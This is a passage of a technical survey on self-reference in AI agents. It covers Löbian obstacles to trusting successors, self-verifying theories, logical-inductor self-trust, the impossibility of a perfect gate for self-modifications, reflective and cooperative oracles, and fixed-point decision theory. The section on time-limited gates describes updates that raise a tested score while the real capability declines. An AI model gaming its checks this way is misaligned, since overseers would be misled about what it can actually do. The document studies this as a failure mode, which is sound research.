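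Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the axiom doesn't let you infer φ from a proof of φ, only a slightly different statement. The theorems of Tκ are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ = 0, the axioms add nothing to PA, so the theorems are true for 0. That makes the axioms true for κ = 1, so the theorems are true for 1, and so on. So no accident happens after any finite number of steps.

We can see this from outside, but an agent that uses Tκ can't prove it. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, and if κ were 0, its rule would guarantee nothing. The approach also suits only some goals. In the button example, the axiom gives no information about the successor when κ = 0, so the agent can't prove on trust alone that the button will ever be pressed. It therefore presses the button itself. This avoids the procrastination paradox, but it also means the agent can't leave the button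 to a successor that would have pressed it, unless it can predict that successor's behaviour directly.

Fallenstein and Soares report a related result in which the theories needn't weaken at all. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories T₁, T₂, …, each of which proves that the next is right about statements that some checkable property holds at every time t, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". The claim that one action's total reward is at least another's also fits this form, if later rewards count for less and all the quantities are rational and computable. It can be written as the claim that, for any two dates, the first action's reward up to one date, plus the most that could still follow, is at least the second action's reward up to the other date. Since the theories prove only true statements, a chain of agents that use these theories can't prove that waiting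 is as good as pressing the button if none of them will ever press it.

### Weaver's assertibility

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, weakens what an agent says about its own proofs. He starts with a machine M that reasons in a system S and may take some action once it has proved a sentence A. Löb's theorem gets in its way even before it tries to build an independent successor:

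- *Naturalistic trust.* M builds an assistant that proves theorems in S, and the assistant reports a proof of A. M can't act until it has checked the proof line by line, although it already knows how the check will end.
- *Reflective trust.* M proves that A has a proof, but that proof is too long to write out.
- *Reflectively coherent trust.* M proves that S proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, but needs "A(n) for every n" in order to act.
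- *Disjunctive trust.* M proves "A is true, or S proves A".

We could let M act on a proof of □A (the statement that A is provable) as well as on a proof of A. That solves the problems of naturalistic and reflective trust, but not the other two. M also couldn't ignore the boxes, because PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Dropping "PA proves" from both halves of that conditional gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

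No consistent system S that includes PA and has a computable list of axioms can be reflectively coherent. Let A(n) be the statement that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S proves that, for every n, it proves A(n), because either a finite check confirms that n is not such a code, or n is such a code and S proves everything. If S could then conclude that A(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

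Weaver therefore adds a predicate to S, "is assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. It is an axiom that if A, then A is assertible, but the converse is not an axiom, and the law of excluded middle doesn't apply to statements about assertibility. Let L be the liar sentence "L is not assertible". If we assume L, then L is assertible by the axiom and not assertible by its own content, so L is false. A contradiction would follow if we also had the converse or excluded middle, but none follows without them.

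The enlarged system proves that everything it proves is assertible, which is a statement of its own soundness with "assertible" in place of "true". Weaver shows that if S is sound, the enlarged system never proves a false arithmetical sentence and never proves that one is assertible. He then adds a rule that if proving A would permit M to take an action, proving "A is assertible" permits it too. This solves all four problems. For example, if M proves "A is true, or S proves A", then A is assertible in either case, and M may act.

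However, the rule can fail if S has a false axiom. For example, suppose S is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". S is consistent, but its enlarged system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and from this that every sentence is. M could then do anything, even though it would never have proved a contradiction.

A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve, because M must vouch in advance for every judgement that leads it to act. Weaver suggests letting the successor only prove theorems while M takes all the actions. For successors that must act, he introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each 1 greater than the next. The first agent acts if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that …"), the second uses κ₂, and so on. The first agent can approve the handover because it can derive its own condition from the second agent's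 by adding one layer of assertibility.

The constants can't all stand for ordinary natural numbers, because no natural number has infinitely many others below it. The system is still consistent, because each proof uses only finitely many of the constants. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem has a standard solution. The construction also doesn't prevent procrastination. In the button example, each agent can prove that its successor will find some permitted action, since pressing the button is always permitted. Each agent may therefore leave the button to its successor, and the claim that the goal is assertible κ₁ times over never leads to the goal itself.

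### Giving up multiplication

Another remedy is to use a theory too weak for the incompleteness theorem to apply. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, reviews his 25 years of work on consistent theories that assert their own consistency. A diagonal construction makes the assertion easy to write. We add an axiom saying that nobody can derive 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this very axiom. Adding it to PA produces an inconsistent theory, because the new theory proves its own consistency. Willard looked for theories that remain consistent when we add such an axiom.

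His theories can express "x times y equals z", but they don't prove that every x and y have a product. This affects reasoning about proofs, which are strings of symbols coded as numbers. The code for two joined strings is about as large as the product of their separate codes, so a theory that can't prove that products exist may be unable to prove that any two proofs can be joined. Rule D2 in the proof of Löb's theorem depends on joining proofs. The self-referring sentence still exists, but the theory can't carry out the rest of the diagonal argument.

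How much arithmetic a theory has to give up to prove its own consistency depends on the rules of proof. Ordinary proofs use modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B". With ordinary proofs, no natural theory that proves x + 1 exists for every x can prove its own consistency, so Willard has to drop that statement. Semantic tableaux break sentences into their parts and don't use modus ponens. With tableaux, a theory can keep "every number has a successor" and "every two numbers have a sum", but it still has to drop "every two numbers have a product".

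The theories nevertheless prove a version of every PA theorem of the form "all numbers have property P", where P is checkable. The main drawback is that very large numbers take many more steps to reach. In PA we get 2^(2^100) by starting from 2 and squaring a hundred times. With addition and doubling, each doubling raises the exponent by only 1, so we need about 10³⁰ of them. Willard argues that practical problems don't require short proofs that such numbers exist, but that a mature reasoner needs some grasp of its own consistency.

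A self-verifying theory proves its own consistency, but an agent needs more than that to hand over to a successor. Consistency rules out a proof of 0 = 1, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements about what an action will do. The version with addition proves consistency only for tableau proofs, so its guarantee doesn't cover a successor that proves a lemma and then reasons from it by modus ponens.

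### Trusting one's own later prices

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) mentions Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Logical inductors, the computable markets in sentences from the previous section, provide a positive result about trust. It concerns an inductor's prices on a later day f(n), where f is any function with f(n) > n that isn't too hard to compute.

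Let φ₁, φ₂, … be an efficiently generated sequence of sentences. As n grows, the price of φₙ on day n approaches the price the inductor expects it to have on a later day f(n). To see why, suppose φₙ costs 40 cents on day n, while a bundle of shares that will pay out φₙ's price on day f(n) costs 60. A trader can buy φₙ, sell the bundle and keep the 20 cents. On day f(n), it sells φₙ for exactly what it owes on the bundle. If such opportunities kept arising, the trader would exploit the market.

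The self-trust theorem makes a similar claim about cases where the later price is high. Fix a probability p, and let w be a soft version of the statement "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is above p". It is 0 if the price is at most p, rises steadily to 1 as the price exceeds p by a small margin δₙ, and stays at 1 from there on. Let E(X) be the expected value of X according to the prices on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

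E(w·φₙ) ≥ p·E(w),

apart from an error that tends to 0 as n grows. Roughly, if the inductor learned that it would later consider φₙ more than 95% likely, it would already consider φₙ at least 95% likely. For example, suppose φₙ costs 30 cents today and E(w) is 0.2 for p = 0.95. Then the cases in which the price will rise above 95 cents and φₙ is true account for at least 0.95 × 0.2, or 19, of those 30 cents.

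Trying to repeat the proof of Löb's theorem for "0 = 1" shows why the theorem doesn't interfere. The auxiliary sentence ψₙ would be equivalent to "if the price of ψₙ on day f(n) is above p, then 0 = 1", or simply "the price of ψₙ on day f(n) is at most p". This liar sentence is certainly false given that its later price is above p, so a self-trust theorem with a sharp threshold would be false. With the soft threshold, the inductor expects the later price to exceed p by so little, if at all, that w is close to 0. Both sides of the inequality then tend to 0, and no contradiction arises. The inductor trusts its later prices in general but can still disagree with them about liar sentences. The next steps of Löb's proof would also fail, because they combine beliefs by D2, which doesn't hold for probabilities above a threshold.

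The theorem describes what happens to an infinite sequence of sentences as n grows, so it guarantees nothing definite about any one decision. No program can calculate in general how long an inductor's prices take to settle, so an agent that has to decide on day 100 whether to start an irreversible process can't tell whether the error is small yet. Even a small error matters if the inductor assigns a low probability to a high later price. If E(w) is 0.001 and the error is 0.002, the inequality puts no lower bound on the probability of φₙ in those cases.

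The theorem also covers only beliefs. It contains no goal, so we can't conclude from it whether an agent with these beliefs would press the button or leave it for tomorrow. The later prices come from the same algorithm, whereas a successor may run a different one or have faulty hardware. Demski and colleagues address actions by sketching basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory.

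### A general test for self-modifications

One could test each proposed update and accept only improvements, instead of relying on a successor's reasoning. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test does this perfectly for all programs. An agent is a program p, and a proposed update is another program q. Each program has a true score J, which may be uncomputable, and q improves on p if J(q) > J(p). A *gate* is a program that reads p and q, always halts, and either accepts or rejects the update. It could be a test suite or a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

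The impossibility already holds for a simple score. Let J be 1 for a program that halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 for every other program. Take a program p that outputs 0, and let V be any gate. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs V on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement on p, so V is unsound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V is incomplete.

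This is "do the opposite" again, with the gate's verdict as the forecast. The proof requires the gate to always halt. A gate for this p could run q and accept if q outputs 1. If q is the contrary program, this gate would run q, which would run the gate, and so on forever. This is the ⊥ solution, in which q scores 0 and the gate never wrongly accepts it. But a gate that may never halt is of little use for deciding on updates.

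Moser and colleagues also consider an easier task. A *searcher* reads the code of a program that generates a list of proposals, and must return an improvement if the list contains one. Suppose the generator proposes a program q followed by endless copies of p. By the recursion theorem, q can run the searcher on this generator and output 0 if the searcher returns q, and 1 otherwise. In the first case, the searcher has returned a program that is not an improvement, and in the second, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

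Allowing the gate to flip coins doesn't help if it must be right with probability at least 2/3 on every pair. If it halts for every sequence of flips, a deterministic program can simulate all the sequences and return the more likely answer. That program would be a deterministic gate that is right on every pair, which is impossible. A reflective oracle answers at random about the contrary program, but it is then right only half the time, and no program can compute the oracle. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an attacker to construct q, but q still exists.

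Moser and colleagues say that their techniques are classical and that the theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. The new parts are the explicit bad candidate, the result about searchers, and a precise account of the assumptions. The theorems assume that the score depends only on what a program computes, not on its text, and that at least two programs have different, comparable scores. They also assume that programs may run for any length of time, that candidates may contain the gate, and that the gate must handle every possible program. The theorems therefore don't rule out self-improvement, or a good gate for a restricted kind of update. They also don't apply to a gate that consults a human, though they give no reason to think that a human would judge every program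 correctly.

A gate can easily be sound if it needn't be complete. It can reject everything or, more usefully, accept only updates that come with a proof of improvement in a sound system, as the Gödel machine does. Such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the pairs that a proof-checking gate accepts, but no program can list all the true improvements, because some depend on p never producing a 1. The theorem doesn't establish whether the missed improvements matter. The Löbian obstacle is more specific about this, since it concerns a successor that uses the same proof system and rule as the agent.

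Perfect gates become possible if a program counts as successful only when it outputs 1 within T steps. A searcher can then run a fixed number of proposals for T steps each and return the first that scores above p. The contrary program does not break this search, because the searcher takes more than T steps to finish. A candidate that runs the searcher inside itself therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

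Time limits introduce a different problem, which involves no self-reference. Suppose the original program solves all ten tasks but takes slightly more than T steps on each, so it scores 0 under the time limit. The first update solves one task quickly, solves eight slowly and fails the last. The gate accepts it because its limited score is 1, even though it solves only nine tasks. Each further update solves one more task quickly but loses the ability to solve another. After five updates, the limited score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve without the time limit has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast such losses can grow if the program that proposes the updates adapts to the testing schedule.

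## Choosing among several fixed points

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each copies the other's probability of cooperating. With a reflective oracle, they can do this using Eisenstat's procedure, which reproduces another machine's output probability through coin flips and oracle calls. If p and q are their probabilities of cooperating, their code requires only that p = q. This is the "copy" equation, and any shared value from 0 to 1 solves it.

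Each of these solutions comes from some reflective oracle. For a given r, let the oracle's replies about both agents change from 1 to 0 at the threshold r. Both agents then cooperate with probability r, so the replies are correct. The agents ask only about each other, so the existence proof can fill in the other replies. With the payoffs used earlier, the first agent averages 1 + 2q − p points, so each agent averages 1 + r when p = q = r. Someone who knows both programs, and knows that they share a reflective oracle, can predict that they will cooperate equally often, but not whether they will average 1 point each, 2 points or something in between.

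Agents can also match their opponents in other ways, and then other theorems apply.

| How the agent matches its opponent | Theorem | Outcome for two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a reflective oracle how likely the opponent is to cooperate | Kakutani | Equal probabilities of cooperating, anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Runs the opponent (CopyBot) | Kleene's least-fixed-point theorem | ⊥, so neither ever moves |
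| Runs the opponent, but cooperates outright with probability ε | Banach | Both cooperate |
| Searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates (FairBot) | Löb | Both cooperate |

As we saw earlier, FairBot and the ε-grounded program cooperate with their copies only because their rules favour cooperation.

The ε-grounded program's rule makes it lose a little to DefectBot. According to a comment on *Cooperative Oracles*, the work on choosing better oracles began as a search for an agent that would never be exploited, even slightly, and would cooperate with its copy whatever reflective oracle they shared. No agent that responds only to its opponent's probability of cooperating can do both. To avoid exploitation, it has to defect against an opponent that is certain to defect. Mutual defection is then a solution when it meets a copy, so some reflective oracle makes both copies defect.

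### Cooperative oracles

Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), a series of posts on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, proposes choosing the oracle by how well the players do. Each player has a utility function and a *fair set*, the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The fair set must consist of the outcomes in which the player's own strategy is one of its permitted responses, and these responses must satisfy Kakutani's conditions. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome is fair to everyone. We choose a fair outcome that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other fair outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Such an outcome exists because we can maximise the first player's utility over the fair outcomes, then the second player's among the outcomes that achieve that maximum,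 and so on.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players cooperate, and suppose each player objects only if the other gets more points. The first player then considers an outcome fair when p ≤ q, and the second when q ≤ p. Both consider it fair exactly when p = q, and the only Pareto optimum among those outcomes is full cooperation.

The method also handles players who disagree about what is fair. Suppose each thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 2.1 points and the other 1.8. For every point by which it falls short of 2.1, it insists that the other fall 0.1 short of 1.8. If both hold out, each gets x points, where

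x = 1.8 − 0.1(2.1 − x),

so x is about 1.77, and each cooperates about 77% of the time. Incompatible demands cost each player less than a quarter of a point compared with full cooperation. Neither can get more than 1.8 from the other, and it gets that much only by accepting the other's terms. The idea of resisting unfair deals in this graduated way comes from Yudkowsky.

Pareto optimality doesn't always single out one outcome. If the second player is CooperateBot and the first has the fair set p ≤ q, every value of p is fair to both. Raising p helps CooperateBot and hurts the first player, so all these outcomes are Pareto optimal. *Cooperative Oracles* leaves the choice among them open.

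Spectators cause a worse problem. Suppose a jailer has no moves in the game but wants the two prisoners to get as few points as possible. Any change that helps both prisoners hurts the jailer, so every outcome with p = q becomes Pareto optimal. Every utility function has an opposite among all possible machines, so an ordinary Pareto condition that counted all of them would exclude nothing.

Garrabrant's remedy takes account of who depends on whom. A player depends on another if its strategy or utility function asks the oracle about the other, directly or through a chain of such questions. In *Cooperative Oracles*, an outcome r′ is a *stratified Pareto improvement* on r for player i if

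- player i is better off in r′,
- every player that i depends on is at least as well off, and
- every player that does not depend on i acts as it did in r.

The jailer depends on the prisoners but not vice versa, so the jailer's losses don't count against an improvement for the prisoners. Full cooperation is again the only optimum. The last condition prevents a better result in one game from changing what happens in an unrelated game that uses the same oracle.

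With finitely many players, an optimum always exists. We can find one by choosing a Pareto optimum for a group that depends on nobody outside it, holding that group's actions fixed, and moving on to the players who depend on it. This method fails if the chain of dependence has no beginning. Suppose there is a player for every integer, and each wants to output 1 as often as possible. Each player must do so half as often as the player before it, but may choose freely if the player before it never outputs 1. In any solution, some player and everyone before it never output 1. That player would do better by always outputting 1, and this would harm nobody it depends on, so no solution is optimal for everyone. Garrabrant therefore also accepts limits of optimal outcomes. In this game, one such limit is the outcome in which nobody ever outputs 1, although every player could do better.

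A comment on the post shows that the definition of dependence is fragile. If the jailer can give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ points to whichever prisoner it likes, with the three utilities still adding up to zero, then the prisoners depend on the jailer and every outcome with p = q is optimal again. Garrabrant agreed and had no solution.

One can also object to giving each program a utility function at all. The function may be only a comment in the source code, with no effect on what the program does. If a comment in one of the two matching agents specified a preference for mutual defection, every outcome with p = q would be Pareto optimal, even though neither program's behavior with a given oracle would change.

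### An outcome that no oracle produces

A Pareto condition may select a combination of strategies, but some oracle still has to produce it. A later theorem guarantees that such an oracle exists for finitely many players who always halt, query the oracle only about each other, and respond continuously to each other's probabilities. Continuity is a severe restriction. It excludes best responses in Matching Pennies, where a player switches abruptly from one choice to the other as the opponent's probability of playing heads passes 1/2.

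Replacing continuity with Kakutani's weaker conditions may not work if a player's permitted responses are everything it could do with some reflective oracle, because these responses need not form a convex set. Suppose player A flips a fair coin to return 0 or 1, and player B asks the oracle whether A returns 1 with probability above 1/2. If the oracle replies 0, B makes move 3. If it replies 1, B asks again, then makes move 1 if the second reply is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. Because the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may reply 1 with any probability x. B then makes moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x, which trace a non-convex curve as x varies.

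| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| x = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Half-and-half mixture of these two | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| x = √0.625, about 0.79 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

Move 1 has the same probability as in the mixture only if x is √0.625, but then the other two probabilities don't match the mixture's. So no oracle produces the mixture, and Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply to B's responses.

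### Why any rule for choosing must jump

Let one agent copy its opponent exactly, and let the other cooperate with the opponent's probability plus t, cut off at 0 and 1. This is the shifted "copy" equation again, so both always cooperate when t is positive and both always defect when t is negative. We can plot the solutions against t:

```
probability of
cooperating

     1                 +----------------
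                       |
                       |
     0  ---------------+
                     t = 0
```

A selection rule assigns one point on this figure to each t, so its value must jump from 0 to 1 at t = 0. Choosing at random among the solutions doesn't remove the jump, because there is only one solution on each side of t = 0.

A tiny change in one agent can therefore lower each agent's score from 2 points to 1 under every selection rule, including the Pareto rule. The choice of rule affects only the outcome at the tie.

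Szymik (2013), in *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property*, uses a similar figure to prove more generally that a convex subset of a Banach space (a vector space with a notion of length and no missing limits) allows a continuous choice of fixed points for every continuously varying function only if it is a single point. Any larger convex set contains a segment, and some continuous map sends the whole set onto that segment without moving the segment's points, so the counterexample on the segment extends to the whole set.

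When Banach's theorem applies, a small change to the function moves its fixed point only a limited distance. If two functions shrink distances by a factor c < 1, their fixed points differ by at most 1/(1 − c) times the greatest distance between the functions' values. Suppose an ε-grounded program cooperates outright with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise copies its opponent, whose probability of cooperating is 0.01 lower than the program's. The program's probability of cooperating, p, then satisfies p = 0.1 + 0.9(p − 0.01), so p is 0.91 instead of 1. The same change can reduce cooperation between exact copiers from 100% to zero. A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but more sensitive to such changes.

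The solutions themselves form an unbroken set in the figure, because the vertical line joins the two horizontal ones. Felix Browder proved in 1960 that this always happens when a continuous function on a cube varies continuously with t. The solutions, plotted against t, contain a connected set that reaches from one end of the range of t to the other. Solan and Solan (2021), in *Browder's Theorem through Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, give a proof that needs only Brouwer's theorem, and an example that shows how little comfort this offers. On [−1, 1], let

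f(x) = (1 − t)x + t·sin(1/t)

for t > 0, and f(x) = x for t = 0. For every positive t the only fixed point is sin(1/t), which swings between −1 and 1 infinitely often as t shrinks to 0. The solutions still form a connected set, but no choice at t = 0 is the limit of the choices before it.

Computing an equilibrium runs into the same difficulty. *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?* (2009) shows that finding an equilibrium from payoffs given as real numbers is discontinuous, and therefore not computable, even in the simplest cases. The problem already arises with one player and two actions, because estimates, however close, can't confirm that two payoffs are exactly equal.

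Pareto optimality adds its own instability. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. Players divide the possible outcomes into small cells, judge each cell by the utilities at its centre, and take turns ruling out the cells they like least. The procedure can always continue until one cell is left, and no other cell is a Pareto improvement on it.

A comment points out that small errors at the centres can hide large gains. Suppose the last cell gives three players utilities of 2, 2 and 3. Another cell contains an outcome worth 100, 100 and 3, but its centre is worth 100, 100 and 2.9999999. The third player gets a ten-millionth less at that centre, so the second cell doesn't count as an improvement. Using smaller cells doesn't guarantee a better result. A weaker requirement, that no outcome make every player better off by more than some fixed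 δ, still seems to hold despite such errors.

### Choosing an oracle at random

These jumps matter to an agent predicting how its own policy will affect the outcome. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to decisions based on an outcome that changes abruptly with the policy. Victor Klee proved in 1961 that if a function from a compact convex set to itself has jumps no larger than ε, it moves some point by at most slightly more than ε. *An optimal Brouwer's fixed point theorem for discontinuous functions* (2025) finds the best possible bound for functions on a ball. But a jump from certain defection to certain cooperation covers the whole range of probabilities, so Klee's bound is useless in that case.

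Kakutani's theorem allows vertical lines in the figure but not gaps, and the solutions for reflective oracles can have gaps. The machine that copies the oracle's reply about itself, for example, has only the solutions 0, 1/2 and 1. In *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles*, Jessica Taylor fills the gaps by drawing a whole oracle at random. Each draw fixes the answers to all the machines' queries together, so the answers can be correlated. A machine queries the oracle for an option with the highest expected value, conditional on the answer it receives. The distribution over oracles is reflective if every answer that can occur is an option with the highest expected value conditional on that answer.

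In the earlier game, two players each get 1 point if they choose the same action. With an ordinary reflective oracle, both choose action 0, both choose action 1, or each chooses independently with equal odds. Taylor's version also allows a shared random draw that assigns both players action 0 with probability 0.3 and both action 1 with probability 0.7. A player assigned action 0 knows that the other was assigned it too, so action 0 is the best choice.

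Taylor proves that reflective distributions exist, again with Kakutani's theorem, and that any mixture of two of them is reflective. The mixture is reflective because an answer that is best under each distribution, conditional on it occurring, is also best under the mixture. The map from the game's parameters to the set of reflective distributions also has a closed graph, so it satisfies Kakutani's conditions and can be used inside another fixed-point argument about agents choosing their policies.

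These distributions correspond to *correlated equilibria*, in which players follow advice from a shared random source and no player gains by deviating from it. Approximate correlated equilibria can be computed in polynomial time, and Taylor conjectures that approximate reflective distributions over finitely many queries can be too. The construction covers only finitely many machines that provably halt, and a machine's question may not depend on the distribution of its own answer, which excludes the liar machine. The construction also allows more solutions, so we still need a way to choose among them.

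### Choosing what to believe

Stuart Armstrong gives an example of how bad the outcome of an accurate prediction can be. A donor has written you a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks you to predict how much you will get. The donor then gives you £1 less than you predict, though never less than nothing. The only accurate prediction is £0, so if you predict accurately, you get nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than you predict, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Changing the £1 to a penny or changing the amount on the original cheque doesn't affect either result. An accurate prediction can therefore lead to an outcome far from what would have happened without a prediction.

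In his other example, several predictions could be accurate. The owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI to forecast next year's profit. If the forecast is zero, the owner may expect disaster and close the company, which makes the forecast true. If it is $10 million, the owner may stake everything on the one risky project that could earn that much. An AI trained only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the forecast that is better for the owner.

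In *fixed-point decision theory*, or FixDT, an agent starts with a function f that maps each probability distribution it might believe to the probabilities that would hold if it believed it. The agent must believe a fixed point of f, and it chooses the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a pill works exactly when you expect it to work. Both "it will cure me" and "it won't" are self-confirming, so under FixDT an agent that wants to be cured believes the first. Abram Demski set out the theory and credits the idea mainly to Garrabrant.

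The agent cannot simply believe whatever would have the best consequences. If it chooses the belief x because it expects f(x) to follow, then it actually expects f(x), and the outcome would depend on that expectation instead of on x.

In this theory, an agent's actions are a special case of self-confirming beliefs. If a robot's motor turns on with exactly the probability that the robot assigns to its turning on, every probability is a fixed point. These fixed points are the robot's options, so choosing the best one is the same as choosing the best action. The need to choose is part of the decision problem, not a defect of Brouwer's theorem. Demski points out that conditions like Banach's, which often make the fixed point unique, would leave the agent nothing to choose.

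This is a good answer to the complaint that the theorem doesn't pick a solution, but it doesn't remove the jumps. In an ordinary decision, the best action changes abruptly when one option overtakes another in value, but the agent's payoff changes gradually because the two options are equally good at that point. In the earlier figure, however, mutual cooperation stops being a solution when t falls below 0, so the payoff drops abruptly too.

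The robot also has to learn which beliefs are self-confirming. Suppose it gives equal weight to the true hypothesis, that the motor turns on with the forecast probability x, and to a false one, that it turns on with probability x/2. The average is 3x/4, whose only fixed point is 0, so the robot forecasts that the motor will stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this correctly, so the robot never learns that it could have turned the motor on. The trader who makes an action look bad relies on a similar lack of evidence, because the action isn't taken and the trader never has to pay for the bet.

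Demski expects agents to be able to learn *attractive* fixed points, where a forecast slightly off the fixed point produces a result closer to it. But the attractive fixed points may be the bad ones. Suppose a news service forecasts bank runs, and its reports frighten depositors, so each week there are slightly more runs than it forecast. If it raises its forecasts to make them more accurate, it causes still more runs.

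With several agents, it is unclear what choosing the best fixed point means. If one player always makes its best response and a second player knows this, the second can pick its favourite Nash equilibrium. If both try to pick, each has to know how the other would respond to a different pick, and the fixed-point equation doesn't contain that information.

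## Letting every agent read every other agent

Agents with a reflective oracle need the recursion theorem to refer to themselves and Kakutani's theorem to provide the oracle. Garrabrant (2018), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, a post he first published in March 2017, asked whether a single object could do both jobs. Is there a topological space X with a continuous surjection onto the space of continuous functions from X to [0, 1]? (A topological space is a set with a notion of nearness, and a surjection is a map that reaches every element of its target.)

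Each point of X represents an agent. An agent sees one other agent and then takes action 0 or 1, so its policy is a function from X to [0, 1], which gives the probability of action 1 against each opponent. Write f(x, y) for the probability that agent x takes action 1 when it sees agent y. Garrabrant has three requirements:

- *Each policy is continuous.* A small change in the opponent changes the agent's response only slightly.
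- *The map from agents to policies is continuous.* A small change in an agent changes its policy only slightly. An opponent that responds continuously to the agent's policy then also responds continuously to the agent.
- *The map is surjective.* Every continuous policy belongs to some agent.

In other words, f is a continuous table in which every continuous function from X to [0, 1] appears as a row. This is the table in Lawvere's theorem, restricted to continuous functions.

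The first requirement alone excludes some good players. According to a comment on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, no agent in X can play Matching Pennies perfectly if its opponent can vary continuously across the point where the best response jumps.

A space like this would give a short proof of Brouwer's theorem in one dimension. Let h be any continuous function from [0, 1] to itself. The policy "on seeing y, take action 1 with probability h(f(y, y))" is continuous, so some agent a follows it. When a sees itself, f(a, a) = h(f(a, a)), so f(a, a) is a fixed point of h. Brouwer's theorem would then follow from Lawvere's, which would unite the diagonal and topological families. Garrabrant credits the connection to Qiaochu Yuan, who asked the same question three years earlier.

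### Why the diagonal argument does not refute it

Cantor's argument needs a function with no fixed point, such as the one that swaps 0 and 1. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, so the argument doesn't apply to the interval. It does apply to a circle, because a quarter turn is continuous and moves every point. No agent can therefore have the policy "on seeing y, return f(y, y) moved by a quarter turn". Garrabrant suggests using the circle as a quick check, because any construction that would work equally well for a circle must be wrong.

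A diagonal argument can still exclude particular choices of X. Suppose agents are infinite strings of bits, and two strings are close if they agree on a long initial stretch. Some fixed number of bits of y is enough to estimate f(y, y) to within 1/6 for every y. Let a policy return 1 if this estimate is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The policy is continuous because it depends on only a fixed number of bits. It returns 1 only if f(y, y) is below 2/3, and 0 only if f(y, y) is at least 1/3, so its response to y never equals f(y, y). No agent a can have this policy, because a's response to itself is f(a, a), which the policy never returns when given a.

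This argument works because the space of strings is disconnected. If X is connected, every continuous policy u satisfies u(y) = f(y, y) for some y. X must contain an agent that always takes action 1 and one that never does. The difference u(y) − f(y, y) is at most 0 at the first agent and at least 0 at the second. Since the difference is continuous and X is connected, it equals 0 somewhere.

Even without a diagonal contradiction, a suitable X may not exist. Trimble, in *Cantor's theorem for posets*, considers the set {0, 1} with 0 below 1. Every order-preserving function from this set to itself has a fixed point, but no ordered set Y has an order-preserving surjection onto the order-preserving functions from Y to {0, 1}. Scott's space D does have such a surjection if we count only functions that are continuous in the sense of Kleene's least-fixed-point theorem. Whether a suitable X exists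 can therefore depend on which functions count as policies.

### Spaces that cannot work

Garrabrant first asked for a homeomorphism, which would give each policy exactly one agent and make the agent depend continuously on the policy. Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible. In the proof of Brouwer's theorem above, h determines a policy, which would determine the agent a. If both steps were continuous, the fixed point f(a, a) would vary continuously with h. But the shifted "copy" function shows that no rule can choose fixed points continuously. A surjection may still exist, but no continuous rule can choose an agent for each policy.

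David Simmons proved three further negative results in the comments on Garrabrant's post. The first is that no uniformly continuous table on a metric space has every uniformly continuous policy as a row. A function is uniformly continuous if, for any given output precision, a single input precision suffices everywhere. This is a natural condition if an agent must compute its response with resources that don't depend on which opponent it sees.

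A policy that reacts to finer differences than the table does cannot be one of its rows. For example, suppose the agents are the numbers in [0, 1] and f never changes by more than ten times the change in its inputs. The policy √y rises by 0.01 between y = 0 and y = 0.0001, but every row of f changes by at most 0.001 there, so √y is not a row.

For a general f, Cantor's argument applies if there is a minimum distance between agents, because every function is then uniformly continuous. Otherwise, Simmons chooses increasingly close pairs of agents so that every row changes by less than 2⁻ᵏ across the k-th pair. He then constructs a uniformly continuous policy that changes by more than 2⁻ᵏ across the k-th pair, for every k.

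The second result extends this to functions that are uniformly continuous on every bounded set, and the third uses the second to exclude all locally compact Polish spaces. A Polish space has a complete metric and a countable set with points arbitrarily close to every point, so finite data can approximate any point. In a locally compact space, every point has a compact neighbourhood. For such a Polish space, Simmons chooses a metric in which closed bounded sets are compact. Every continuous function is then uniformly continuous on bounded sets, so the second result applies.

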